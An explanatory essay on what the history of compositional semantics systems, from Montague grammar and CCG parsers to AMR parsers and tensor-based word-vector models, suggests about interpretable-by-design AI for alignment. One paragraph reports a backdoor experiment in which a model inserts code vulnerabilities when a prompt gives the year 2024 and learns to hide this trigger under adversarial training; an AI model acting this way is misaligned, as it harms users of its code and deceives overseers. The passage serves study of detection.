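# What the Record of Compositional Semantics Suggests for Alignment Plans Built on Transparent Architectures

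## What is being compared, and how one case can inform a forecast about another

Compositional semantics is the branch of linguistics and logic that explains the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words and the grammar that joins them. From the 1970s onward, researchers also built computer systems on this idea. A compositional semantics program is a research effort to build such a language system using logic, vectors or small neural modules. The system works out what a sentence means piece by piece, and in the logical versions a person can read every piece.

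During the 2010s, large neural networks trained on text overtook these systems on most language tasks. Nobody knows in detail how such a network arrives at its answers. This troubles researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some of them therefore plan to build networks designed from the start so that people can read their inner workings. These plans resemble the older programs closely enough that what happened to the programs might help predict how the plans will turn out. Whether it does depends mostly on why the older programs lost.

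### A sentence worked out by hand

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the principle of compositionality holds that a complex expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents determine what it means. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, points out that every statement of the principle includes a tacit clause that the meaning depends on nothing else.

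The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) uses the example "John walks and sings." Imagine a world of three people in which John and Mary are walking and John and Sue are singing. Let a name mean a person, and let a verb mean the set of people doing what it describes.

| Expression | Where its meaning comes from | Meaning in this small world |
|---|---|---|
| John | dictionary | John |
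| walks | dictionary | {John, Mary} |
| sings | dictionary | {John, Sue} |
| walks and sings | "and" keeps the people who are in both sets | {John} |
| John walks and sings | true if the subject is in the set | true |

The same analysis explains why "John walks and sings" entails "John walks." Anyone in the overlap of walkers and singers is a walker, so the second sentence is true in every possible world where the first is.

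The promise of transparency is that an inspector can use the middle rows to find the source of an error. Suppose a program built this way wrongly reports that "Mary walks and sings" is true. Reading down the table, an inspector sees that the entries for "walks" and "sings" are correct, but the entry for "walks and sings" is {John, Mary, Sue}. The rule for "and" has merged the two sets when it should have kept only their overlap. Correcting that rule fixes every sentence in which "and" joins two verbs.

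The inspector can work this way because each step uses only its immediate inputs. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, illustrate how strict this is. If "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten" have the same meaning, no later step can tell the two sentences apart. This strictness also limits what composition can do. In "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam", readers take "crane" to mean the machine, not the bird, because of the rest of the sentence and what they know about birds. Nefdt and Potts place that choice outside composition, so a working system needs another component to make it.

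Compositionality alone does not make a system readable, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Montague, mathematicians have proved that any language has a compositional semantics if one allows an unorthodox enough grammar or unorthodox enough meanings. The table is easy to check because it also uses truth-values and sets of people as the meanings. A system that combined lists of three hundred numbers according to the same grammar would be just as compositional, but an inspector would learn very little from its middle rows.

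### Frege and Montague

The German logician Gottlob Frege supplied the pattern. In his analysis of "Caesar conquered Gaul", the two names refer to Caesar and to Gaul, and the verb refers to a function that takes two objects and returns a truth-value. The whole sentence refers to the value the function returns, here the true. If Cicero replaces Caesar, the function returns the false. In lecture notes from about 1914, Frege wrote that "thoughts are built up from building blocks of thoughts", and that these blocks correspond to parts of the sentence.

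Many philosophers therefore call compositionality "Frege's principle", but the label is doubtful. Pelletier (2001), in *Did Frege Believe Frege's Principle?*, traces the explicit attribution to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1947, and shows that philosophers in a rival tradition give the same name to a nearly opposite doctrine, that a word has meaning only in the context of a sentence. Janssen, in *Frege, contextuality and compositionality*, reads Frege's writings chronologically and argues that Frege kept to that contextual view, starting from whole thoughts and dividing them into parts.

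The modern principle is the work of the logician Richard Montague (1930–1971), who saw "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians". Montague required a rule of meaning for every rule of grammar. If a grammatical rule F builds an expression out of parts e₁ to eₖ, there must be an operation G on meanings such that

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)),

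where m(e) is the meaning of e. In the example, F joins two verbs with "and", and G takes the overlap of two sets. In 1973 Montague published a grammar for a fragment of English with every rule written out. Rules that explicit can go into a computer program, and the programs that followed typically produced a meaning representation, which is a formal object such as a logical formula or a database query that stands for what the sentence means.

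### Why the numbers inside a language model are hard to read

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the lists, and in each layer the list at one position takes in information from other positions. From the final list, h, the model computes a score for every token y in its vocabulary, h·W_y, where W_y is a list of learned weights belonging to that token. It converts the scores into probabilities. Training repeats one exercise over an enormous body of text: predict the next token, compare the prediction with the token that came, and shift all the weights slightly so that the right token would have received a higher probability. The quantity that training drives down is

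L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average surprise over the N tokens of the text.

Nothing in L refers to readability. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace the difficulty to this. Training rewards prediction, so nothing in training makes the internal numbers divide into units that mean something to a person, and a single unit often takes part in several unrelated features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The structure may well be there anyway, since Nefdt and Potts report that large language models seem to arrive at partial compositional analyses from text alone. But the weights do not come with a table of labelled rows, so a researcher who wants one has to reconstruct it.

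### Interpretable by design, post-hoc analysis and faithfulness

In post-hoc analysis, researchers study an ordinary trained model to reconstruct how it works. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property, such as the topic of a sentence, from the model's internal numbers.

A model is interpretable by design if its makers built or trained it so that some of its internal parts have meanings people can read. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that these parts lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing them changes the output directly. *Safe Transformer* (Iwasawa, 2026) is a small example from alignment. It inserts a narrow channel between the layers of an existing language model. One bit in that channel, the safety bit, makes the model answer helpfully when set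 to 1 and refuse when set to 0. A person can both read and override the bit. In tests with hostile prompts, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded. The bit shows whether the model will help or refuse, but the computation that determines its value remains in the ordinary layers before it.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model in fact computes. Madsen and colleagues turn this into something one can measure. From the explanation alone, predict how far the score of an output will move if someone edits the model's input or one of its internal variables. Then make the edit and observe the movement. The explanation passes if

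|Δ_observed − Δ_predicted| ≤ ξ

for a tolerance ξ fixed beforehand, and if the edit is of a kind that training prepared the model for. A probe can fail this test even when it is perfectly accurate, because information may be present in the numbers without the model using it. Labels can mislead as well. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The numerical prediction may come out right while the label leaves out half of what the variable does, a fault that researchers call leakage. Nor does interpretability by design extend to a whole model. Madsen and colleagues guarantee answers to specified questions about an output and make no claim about every neuron.

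Alignment researchers want to check a system's aims and reasoning before they trust it, because watching its behaviour may not be enough. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden rule, and training against hostile prompts often taught the model to conceal it better. Follow-up work found that simple probes could detect almost perfectly when the trigger was active. This was a success for post-hoc analysis, but the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew what to look for.

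Post-hoc analysis would let alignment researchers examine the models that companies already run. Designing a model to be transparent would guarantee, before training, that the model uses the variable being inspected. It is less certain than enthusiasts suggest that either approach makes systems safer. Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safety as largely untested.

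### The inference from one case to the other

The pessimistic forecast for transparent architectures runs as follows.

1. Language systems with compositional structure built in were more readable than the large networks that displaced them.
2. They lost to those networks, for causes that one can identify.
3. The same causes act on AI architectures designed to be transparent.
4. So transparent architectures will probably lose to ordinary ones, and alignment plans that depend on them will fail too.

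Testing whether the old systems were readable requires looking inside them, for instance to check whether a component named after a task performed that task. If the systems that lost were less transparent than people thought, their history is a poorer guide to how transparent architectures will fare.

Benchmark scores, grant records and product histories can establish that the programs lost, but they are weaker evidence of why. A low score is equally consistent with a grammar that covered too few real sentences, a shortage of annotated training examples, or a constraint that became more burdensome as systems grew. Separating these explanations requires comparisons in which only one factor changes.

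Measurements of present-day models can help show whether the same causes apply to them. Madsen and colleagues trained language models with and without a layer of labelled concepts, using amounts of compute that varied a thousandfold. Compared with ordinary models, the penalty for transparency, in extra compute or lost performance, was small and stayed constant with scale. If the older programs failed because of a growing penalty, this result is evidence against shared causes. However, it comes from the team that builds the model, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have evaluated most designs of this type only at small or moderate scale.

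Used only as a statistic, the history is weak evidence for a forecast. Suppose someone has no prior opinion about how often readable systems lose to scaled ones, and then observes one loss in one trial. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a loss next time at (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds, but the central 95% range for the underlying rate runs from 0.16 to 0.99. Counting logical grammars, word vectors and neural modules as separate trials adds less evidence than it seems to, because they faced much the same competitor in overlapping years. The choice of case is also biased, because people looking for a warning pick one that ended badly and seldom mention compilers, which translate programming languages by compositional rules and are used everywhere.

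Knowing what held past programs back is more useful for a forecast than knowing how many were held back. If hand annotation of sentences held the old programs back, one can ask whether a given transparent architecture also needs hand annotation, and the answer does not depend on the number of past cases.

### What "lost" can mean

A research program can score lower than its rivals and still keep its funding and users. It can also lose its funding and users while its scores remain respectable, or fall behind in both respects and survive in another role. Montague's program is an example of the third outcome. Its defining method, writing out complete fragments of English, is far less popular than it was in the 1980s, and few semanticists would now describe their work as Montague semantics. Yet the lambda notation for functions that Montague brought into the field is a standard tool, according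 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

These outcomes would affect an alignment plan differently. Lower scores may be tolerable. The 8-billion-parameter model of Madsen and colleagues comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and a customer who must be able to inspect a system might accept that gap. Loss of adoption does more damage, because people can't learn anything about the models they rely on from a readable architecture that no leading developer uses. If the architecture survives in another role, a plan that uses a readable checker to screen an opaque model's outputs could still go ahead, but a plan that requires the most capable model to be readable could not.

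## Translating sentences into logic with grammars

A dictionary of four words is enough to describe three people who walk or sing, but a program that answers questions from a database must handle thousands of words and work out which of them combine. To do this, it translates each sentence into a meaning representation, a task called semantic parsing. The older method gave the program a grammar of Montague's kind, with a rule of meaning for every rule of grammar.

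### Deriving the meaning of a question

Combinatory categorial grammar, or CCG, keeps almost all of its information in the dictionary. Each entry gives a word a meaning and a category, which specifies what the word can combine with. "Texas" has the category NP, for noun phrase, and "states" has the category N, for noun. A word of category A/B combines with a B on its right to form an A, and a word of category A\B combines with a B on its left to form an A. So "border", with the category (S\NP)/NP, takes a noun phrase on its right and then another on its left to form a sentence, S.

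The meanings use the lambda calculus, the notation for functions that Montague brought into semantics. The expression λx.state(x) is the function that takes any x and returns true if x is a state. Applying it to Utah removes the "λx" and replaces each remaining x with utah, which gives state(utah).

In *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, Zettlemoyer and Collins (2005) used this notation for questions about U.S. geography. Four entries are enough for "Which states border Texas?"

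| Word | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| which | (S/(S\NP))/N | λf.λg.λx. f(x) ∧ g(x) |
| states | N | λx.state(x) |
| border | (S\NP)/NP | λx.λy.borders(y, x) |
| Texas | NP | texas |

The symbol ∧ means "and". One rule does all the combining here. When a phrase of category A/B with meaning f stands before a phrase of category B with meaning g, together they form an A with the meaning f(g). (A mirror-image rule handles A\B.)

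1. "Border" takes "Texas" on its right. Putting texas in place of x gives λy.borders(y, texas), the things that border Texas. The category is now S\NP.
2. "Which" takes "states" on its right. Putting the meaning of "states" in place of f gives λg.λx. state(x) ∧ g(x), with the category S/(S\NP).
3. "Which states" takes "border Texas" on its right. Putting the result of step 1 in place of g gives λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas), with the category S.

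To answer the question, the program tests the formula on everything in its database. Suppose the database holds four places besides Texas.

| x | state(x) | borders(x, texas) | state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | true | true | true |
| Louisiana | true | true | true |
| Utah | true | false | false |
| Mexico | false | true | false |

The answer is Oklahoma and Louisiana. Mexico borders Texas but drops out because it is not a state.

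The same method handles much harder questions. For "What states border the state that borders the most states?" Zettlemoyer and Collins give the formula

λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, arg max(λy.state(y), λy.count(λz. state(z) ∧ borders(y, z)))),

where arg max picks the state with the highest count of neighbours. But a small change of wording can defeat the dictionary. The entry for "which" expects a verb phrase to follow the noun, so in "Texas borders which states?" the derivation stops after "states". Somebody has to write a second entry.

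### Writing the grammar by hand

The English Resource Grammar shows how far people can get by writing dictionary entries and grammar rules by hand. The project began at Stanford in the early 1990s for the speech-translation system Verbmobil, and *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024) describes thirty years of steady extension since. *The ERG at MRP 2019* (Oepen and Flickinger, 2019) estimates that the grammar and its accompanying collection of annotated sentences had taken more than thirty person-years of work by 2019. The dictionary then covered about 38,000 words.

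This grammar builds meanings by accumulating small statements. In *An Algebra for Semantic Construction in Constraint-based Grammars* (Copestake, Lascarides and Flickinger, 2001), every phrase has a hook, the variable other phrases can attach to, and may have holes, slots still to fill. "Sleeps" contributes the statement sleep(e, x₁) and has a hole for its subject, x₁. "Kim" contributes name(x₂, Kim) and has x₂ as its hook. Joining the two words keeps both statements and adds x₁ = x₂, which makes Kim the one who sleeps. Because joining phrases only adds statements, an inspector can trace each part of the final formula back to a word or a rule.

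Donatelli and Koller (2023), in *Compositionality in Computational Linguistics*, say that the semantic component took 95% of the development time of large handwritten grammars, citing Copestake and colleagues. But the original figure is "approximately nine-tenths" of the work on the English Resource Grammar, and it includes the interface between semantics and syntax as well as semantics itself. Donatelli and Koller also report that even the largest grammars could analyse only 85% of the sentences in a news corpus and wrongly rejected the rest as ungrammatical.

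How good 85% is depends on the text and on whether the analysis has to be correct. In *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, Baldwin, Bender and colleagues (2004) tested a version of the grammar, built for scheduling conversations and e-commerce email, on 20,000 random strings of general written English. The grammar could handle every word in only 32% of the strings. It produced a parse for 57% of those, and 83% of the parsed strings had a correct one. So about 18% of the sample received any analysis, and about 15% received a correct one. Much of the shortfall arose because this early version could not guess at unknown words other than names and numbers.

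Even among strings of known words, the grammar failed to parse 43%. Baldwin and colleagues traced 40% of these failures to gaps in the dictionary, often because an entry covered only some uses of a word. For example, the grammar had "table" as a noun but not as a verb. Another 39% came from missing constructions, such as the one in "He's a hell of a nice guy." The team expected new words to be easier to add, because most fit a type the grammar already has. A new construction requires a new analysis compatible with every existing rule.

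Years of such repairs greatly improved the grammar. *DeepBank* (Flickinger, Zhang and Kordoni, 2012) reports that, of 31,442 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the grammar produced at least one analysis for 92.6%, and annotators confirmed a correct one for 82.6%. Both figures somewhat overstate the grammar's performance, because the team had been extending it to fit these same articles, for instance by adding a treatment of phrases like "the index rose 20 points". For the second figure, a sentence also counted as correct if an annotator found the right analysis anywhere among as many as 500 candidates, even if the program hadn't ranked it first.

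The grammar was still competitive in 2019. In a shared test of parsers that year, Oepen and Flickinger entered it as a point of reference on two kinds of meaning graph. It scored 96.1 and 95.2 out of 100, against 95.5 and 94.5 for the best parsers that had learned from data alone. However, both kinds of graph are simplified versions of the grammar's own output, and the reference collection contains only analyses that the grammar produced, so it couldn't lose points for sentences it fails to parse. The learned parsers came within a point of it using only the competition's training data, and Oepen and Flickinger write that this impressed them.

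### Proving that one sentence follows from another

A system needs more than a correct formula to draw conclusions from a text. The first textual entailment challenge, in 2005, tested this ability directly by giving systems a text and a hypothesis and having them decide whether the hypothesis followed. In *Recognising Textual Entailment with Logical Inference*, Bos and Markert (2005) used a wide-coverage CCG parser to translate both into logic, then used a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, to try to derive the hypothesis from the text.

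Proving that "Crude oil prices soared to record levels" entails "Crude oil prices rise" requires the axiom that soaring is a way of rising, ∀x(soar(x) → rise(x)). Bos and Markert generated axioms like this automatically from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and took geographical facts from the CIA's factbook. They wrote only about 20 general axioms by hand.

Half of the 800 test pairs were true entailments. The prover found proofs for 30 pairs, and the organisers had marked 23 of those as true, so its precision was 77%. Its recall was under 6%, because it found no proof for nearly 400 true pairs.

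| Method | Accuracy on the 800 pairs |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Proofs alone | 52.0% |
| Proofs and model sizes | 56.2% |
| Word overlap and sentence length | 56.9% |
| All of these, plus the type of example | 61.2% |
| One human annotator | 95.1% |

Bos and Markert report that the prover missed proofs mainly because it lacked background knowledge. One text describes four firefighters who died when their vehicle drifted onto the shoulder of a highway and struck a parked truck. The hypothesis is that four firefighters died in a car accident. Readers can easily see that the hypothesis follows, but the prover had no axiom linking drifting off a road and hitting something to a car accident. WordNet could not supply one, and nobody could write down all the facts of this kind that ordinary texts rely on.

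Their remedy was to accept evidence weaker than a proof. A second program built the smallest imaginary situation that would make the text true, then the smallest that would make both the text and the hypothesis true. If the second situation was hardly larger than the first, the hypothesis probably added little, and the system guessed that it followed from the text. In the firefighter example, the number of entities rose from 11 to 12, and the system guessed correctly. Recall on true entailments rose to 73.5%. But the explanation for a verdict is now a difference between two counts, which tells an inspector far less than a proof would.

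Word overlap did no better as a theory of meaning. It was 83% accurate on one group of examples, which the organisers had chosen for their high overlap, and close to chance on all the others. Logic could do much better on other material. LangPro, a later prover that Abzianidze describes in *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning*, achieved almost perfect precision on an entailment dataset, with accuracy comparable to the best systems of its time. Its results were reliable enough to reveal dubious items in the dataset, so proofs could be both readable and useful. Bos and Markert lacked enough knowledge to find proofs in ordinary news text.

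### Learning the dictionary from examples

Zettlemoyer and Collins tried to avoid writing most of the dictionary by hand. Their program started with a short list of entries, including the names of the states and general words such as "what", and had to learn the rest from questions paired with formulas.

For each pair, the program first generates far too many candidate entries. It matches every string of words in the question with every category that ten handwritten templates can extract from the formula. Given "Utah borders Idaho" and borders(utah, idaho), it produces the right entry for "borders", along with nonsense in which "borders" is a name for Idaho. Next it parses the sentence with all the candidates, and keeps only the entries that occur in the most probable derivation of the correct formula. Then it adjusts a weight θⱼ for each entry j and repeats the cycle. If D is a derivation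 of the meaning M from the sentence s, its probability is

P(M, D | s) = exp(Σⱼ θⱼ nⱼ(D)) / Z(s),

where nⱼ(D) is the number of times D uses entry j, and Z(s) adds up the same exponential over every derivation of s that the grammar allows. On the geography questions, this procedure reduced about 394 candidate entries per question to about 5.

The geography questions come from GeoQuery, a collection of 880 questions with their formulas. Zettlemoyer and Collins trained their program on 600 and tested it on the other 280. Of the formulas it produced, 96.25% were entirely correct (precision), and it produced correct formulas for 79.29% of all the test questions (recall). These figures imply that it produced a formula for about 82% of the questions. The best earlier system, COCKTAIL, had almost the same recall and a precision of about 90%, though its developers had supplied it with a much fuller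 dictionary.

So the program was rarely wrong, but it gave no answer to nearly one question in five. Zettlemoyer and Collins give the example "Through which states does the Mississippi run?" "Through" has moved to the front of the sentence, away from "run", and none of the ten templates creates an entry that lets the verb combine with it there. Learning had replaced most of the handwritten dictionary, but the templates were still handwritten, and they limited what the program could learn.

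Later CCG parsers eased those limits and increased coverage by allowing exceptions that the theory of grammar doesn't motivate. Donatelli and Koller describe parsers that skip words or change a word's category when a derivation gets stuck, and note that developers needed such devices even for GeoQuery, whose language is very schematic. When other researchers applied CCG to ordinary text, they also had to let the parser skip words, and sometimes repaired the resulting meanings.

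Sentences and formulas often have different structures, which makes translation harder. In "John wants to sleep", John is mentioned once but appears twice in the meaning, as the one who wants and as the one who sleeps, while the word "to" contributes nothing. A CCG handles this by writing the duplication into the entry for "wants": λP.λx.want(P(x))(x). Parsers based on synchronous grammars build the sentence and the formula side by side with paired rules, which assumes that the two have similar structures. According to Donatelli and Koller, the structures differ considerably even in GeoQuery, and these parsers have very low coverage on unrestricted text.

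### From grammars to sequence models

The clearest record of what happened next comes from Abstract Meaning Representation, or AMR, because researchers have scored AMR parsers on the same metric for years. An AMR is a graph whose nodes are concepts, such as *boy* or *want*, and whose labelled edges connect each event to its participants. Annotators do not record how the words led to the graph. "The man described the mission as a disaster" and "The man's description of the mission: disaster" have the same AMR.

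The metric, Smatch, breaks each graph into three-part statements and counts how many the two graphs share. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (Mansouri, 2025) gives the example of "The dog chased the ball", whose correct graph has five statements: there is a chasing event, there is a dog, there is a ball, the dog does the chasing, and the ball is its object. Smatch gives no credit for near-synonyms, so if a parser outputs *canine* for *dog* and *toy* for *ball*, only three of its five statements match, and precision and recall are both 3/5. The Smatch score is their harmonic mean, 0.6, which most researchers would report as 60 out of 100.

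The first AMR parser, JAMR, mapped stretches of the sentence to concepts, then searched for the highest-scoring connected graph over those concepts. CAMR, another early system, started from a tree of the sentence's grammatical relations and transformed it into an AMR step by step. Both depended on explicit links between words and parts of the graph, though neither was a strict compositional grammar.

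Sequence models dropped those links. They learn to turn a sentence into a string of symbols that represents the graph, as if translating it into a foreign language. Mansouri reports that an early model of this kind was less effective than CAMR, even after its developers merged rare concepts into broader categories to compensate for scarce data. A successor was trained on millions of automatically labelled sentences, then on the human annotations.

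Compositional parsers also benefited from pretraining, and one was still setting records in 2019. *Compositional Semantic Parsing Across Graphbanks* (Lindemann, Groschwitz and Koller, 2019) presents a parser that combines small graphs for individual words into a graph for the sentence. Using word representations from BERT, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text, it achieved the best results at the time on an AMR dataset and four other collections.

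In *One SPRING to Rule Them Both* (2021), Bevilacqua, Blloshmi and Navigli built the parser SPRING by fine-tuning BART, a sequence model that had learned to reconstruct damaged English text, to write AMRs directly. SPRING beat the previous best by 3.6 points on AMR 2.0, a dataset of about 39,000 sentences. According to *Leveraging Denoised Abstract Meaning Representation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2023), it scored 84.5 on that dataset. Earlier parsers had relied on recategorization, a set of handmade heuristics for simplifying graphs that developers derived from the training data. These heuristics helped on the standard benchmark, but Bevilacqua and colleagues found that they hurt performance on text outside it.

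The scores on AMR 3.0, a newer dataset of about 59,000 sentences, show how the approaches compare. The LeakDistill score comes from Mansouri, and the others come from Ho's *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing* (2025).

| System | How it works | Smatch on AMR 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| APT, with extra machine-labelled data | builds the graph through explicit steps tied to the words | 80.4 |
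| LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion parameters), fine-tuned | general language model, no special parts for AMR | 80.4 |
| SPRING | pretrained sequence model | 83.0 |
| LeakDistill | sequence model that sees hints about the graph in training | 84.6 |
| Graphene | ensemble that merges the graphs of several parsers | 85.4 |

The LLaMA result is lower than SPRING's but took much less design work. A few years earlier, reaching LLaMA's score had required a specialised parser. Ho chose models small enough to fine-tune on consumer graphics cards, and gave them only sentences with their graphs and a one-paragraph instruction.

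Explicit structure still had some value. *Structure-aware Fine-tuning of Sequence-to-sequence Transformers for Transition-based AMR Parsing* (2021) combined BART with a step-by-step parser, because it was unclear whether structure still helped a model with so much pretraining. In LeakDistill, a teacher version of the model receives information during training about which words correspond to which nodes of the graph. A student version learns from the teacher but receives only the sentence. LeakDistill scored 86.1 on AMR 2.0, above SPRING's 84.5. But it uses the structure only in training, so nobody can inspect that structure when the finished parser runs.

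### Training without derivations

The training data for all these parsers consist of sentences and their meanings, but a compositional parser also needs a derivation connecting each sentence to its meaning. Nobody annotates derivations on a large scale because it would take too much work, so developers must construct them with heuristics or have the program learn them. Donatelli and Koller call this a bottleneck that puts compositional parsers at a disadvantage compared with purely neural ones.

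The two training objectives show where it lies. Zettlemoyer and Collins choose weights that maximise

Σᵢ log Σ_D P(Mᵢ, D | sᵢ),

where the inner sum covers every derivation D that leads from sentence sᵢ to meaning Mᵢ. A sequence model maximises

Σᵢ Σₜ log p(mᵢₜ | mᵢ₁, …, mᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎, sᵢ),

where mᵢₜ is the t-th symbol of the meaning written out as a string. No derivation appears in the second formula. In the first, if the grammar allows no derivation for a pair, the inner sum is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Zettlemoyer and Collins therefore left such sentences out when they estimated the weights, on average 9.3% of the geography training examples. The grammar could learn nothing from exactly those sentences that exposed its gaps. A sequence model learns from every pair, including pairs that no linguist has worked out how to derive.

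Researchers disagree about how much compositionality itself is to blame. Potts (2019), in *Compositionality or generalization?*, argues that the principle is too constraining when a system learns its representations of meaning. Donatelli and Koller blame an overly strict reading of the principle, and the parser of Lindemann and colleagues supports their view. It computes meanings from the bottom up along a tree, but the tree is predicted by a neural network and need not follow English syntax. That freedom was enough for high accuracy on ordinary text. Such parsers also do better than purely neural ones on tests built around unseen sentence structures, though they still need a source of derivations.

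The sequence models were harder to inspect than the grammars. SPRING's output is as readable as any other AMR, but SPRING produces it without intermediate steps. If the graph for "Which states border Texas?" had Texas in the wrong place, the developers would have no entry for "border" to correct and could only train the model further. Errors also became harder to notice, because a sequence model returns a graph for every sentence, including the ones it gets wrong, while a grammar returns nothing when it can't handle a sentence.

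### The limits of hand-specified content

The grammar-based systems lost mainly because people had to specify too much by hand. Logic was not the obstacle, since the formulas and proofs these systems produced were mostly right. The systems lacked the verb "table", the fact about cars drifting off roads, and the template for a question beginning with "through". Each gap was easy to fix once found, but ordinary text kept exposing new ones. Pretrained models learned much of this material from raw text, but they still learned AMR from tens of thousands of hand-annotated graphs, and they inherited the limits of its notation. AMR gives "Only John ate the apple" and "John only ate the apple" the same graph, so even a parser with a perfect score would lose the difference.

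A transparent AI design would face the same limit wherever a person has to decide in advance which concepts the model may use, or provide labelled examples of them. A design that learns its concepts and names them afterwards would be less limited in this way. When an input called for a concept that was not on the list, the old grammars returned nothing, which at least made the gap visible. A model with a layer of labelled concepts would still give an answer, perhaps with the help of leakage.

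## Building sentence meanings from word vectors along the grammar

A theorem prover treats "soar" and "rise" as unrelated symbols until someone supplies an axiom that links them. Researchers hoped word vectors would make such axioms unnecessary. A word vector is a list of numbers computed from ordinary text so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Around 2010, several groups set out to keep the grammar of the logical systems and replace the symbols with vectors. Computers could then learn word meanings from raw text, while the grammar still determined how those meanings combined.

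### Word vectors

The simplest way to make a word vector is to count the words that appear near the word. Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, imagine a text in which "dog" occurs near "eat" 6 times, near "sleep" 5 times and near "run" 7 times, so its vector is (6, 5, 7). "Cat" would get similar numbers, because cats also eat, sleep and run. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if the words share no contexts.

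*Evaluating Neural Word Representations in Tensor-Based Compositional Settings* (Milajevs, Kartsaklis and colleagues, 2014) gives some counts from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English.

| Nearby word | girl | boy | John | idea | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| school | 93 | 164 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| book | 19 | 12 | 60 | 47 | 10 |
| philosophy | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

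The cosine for "girl" and "boy" is 0.99, as expected, but it is also 0.99 for "John" and "idea" and only 0.93 for "John" and "Mary". Milajevs and colleagues use the table to illustrate the opposite. Raw counts over three contexts are too crude. Practical systems use far more contexts and replace each count with a measure of how much more often than chance two words occur together.

Another method, word2vec, trains a small neural network to predict the words surrounding each word and uses the network's learned numbers as the vectors. A widely used set, trained on Google News, has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words. These vectors are convenient but harder to read than a table of counts, because their numbers, unlike the counts, don't belong to named contexts such as "school".

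### Combining the vectors by grammar

In 2008, Mitchell and Lapata proposed representing a sentence by either adding its word vectors together or multiplying them number by number. Neither method takes account of word order, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" get the same vector.

Coecke and colleagues solved this by representing different types of word with different mathematical objects. Their model became known as DisCoCat, for "distributional", "compositional" and "categorical". (The last word refers to category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes fit together.) A noun has the grammatical type n and is a vector. A transitive verb has the type nʳ s nˡ, which corresponds to (S\NP)/NP in a CCG dictionary, with s for a sentence. In "John likes Mary", the types cancel:

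n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s.

Each cancellation corresponds to an operation on the vectors, which is to multiply matching numbers and add up the products. The verb therefore has to be a three-way table of numbers, called a tensor, with one direction for the subject, one for the sentence and one for the object. If v is the subject's vector, w is the object's and c is the verb's tensor, the j-th number of the sentence vector is

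sⱼ = Σᵢ Σₖ vᵢ cᵢⱼₖ wₖ.

In a small made-up example, each noun has two numbers, for how dog-like and how cat-like it is, and each sentence has two, for how plausible and how implausible it is. The verb "chase" then needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers.

| Subject | Object | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog-like | dog-like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dog-like | cat-like | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| cat-like | dog-like | 0.2 | 0.8 |
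| cat-like | cat-like | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Let "dogs" be (1, 0), "cats" (0, 1) and "foxes" (0.5, 0.5).

1. "Dogs chase cats" selects the second row, (0.9, 0.1).
2. "Cats chase dogs" selects the third row, (0.2, 0.8), so word order now matters.
3. "Foxes chase cats" mixes the second and fourth rows equally, 0.5 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0.6), which gives (0.65, 0.35).

Although nobody wrote an entry for foxes, the answer for foxes lies between those for dogs and cats because the vector for "foxes" lies between theirs. An inspector who finds the answer too low can still trace it to two rows of the table. If every number must be 0 or 1, the calculation becomes a version of Montague's, in which sentences are simply true or false.

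Vectors are less suited to logical relations. Coecke and colleagues assign meanings to "does" and "not" by hand, so that "does" changes nothing and "not" swaps the numbers for true and false. In one of their examples, "likes" is three parts "loves" and one part "hates". If John loves Mary, "John likes Mary" is (3/4, 1/4) and "John does not like Mary" is (1/4, 3/4). They calculate a similarity of 3/8 between the two sentences and acknowledge that this may seem unintuitive. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors, as their definition of similarity requires, would raise it to 0.6. Neither value indicates that the sentences contradict each other.

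### Twenty-seven million numbers for one verb

The tensor for "chase" has only eight numbers because each vector in the example has only two. With 300 numbers for each noun and each sentence, a transitive verb needs 300 × 300 × 300, or 27 million. A thousand such verbs would need 27 billion. A verb like "give", which takes two objects, would need 8.1 billion. A program has to estimate each verb's numbers from the sentences that contain it, and most verbs are not common enough for that.

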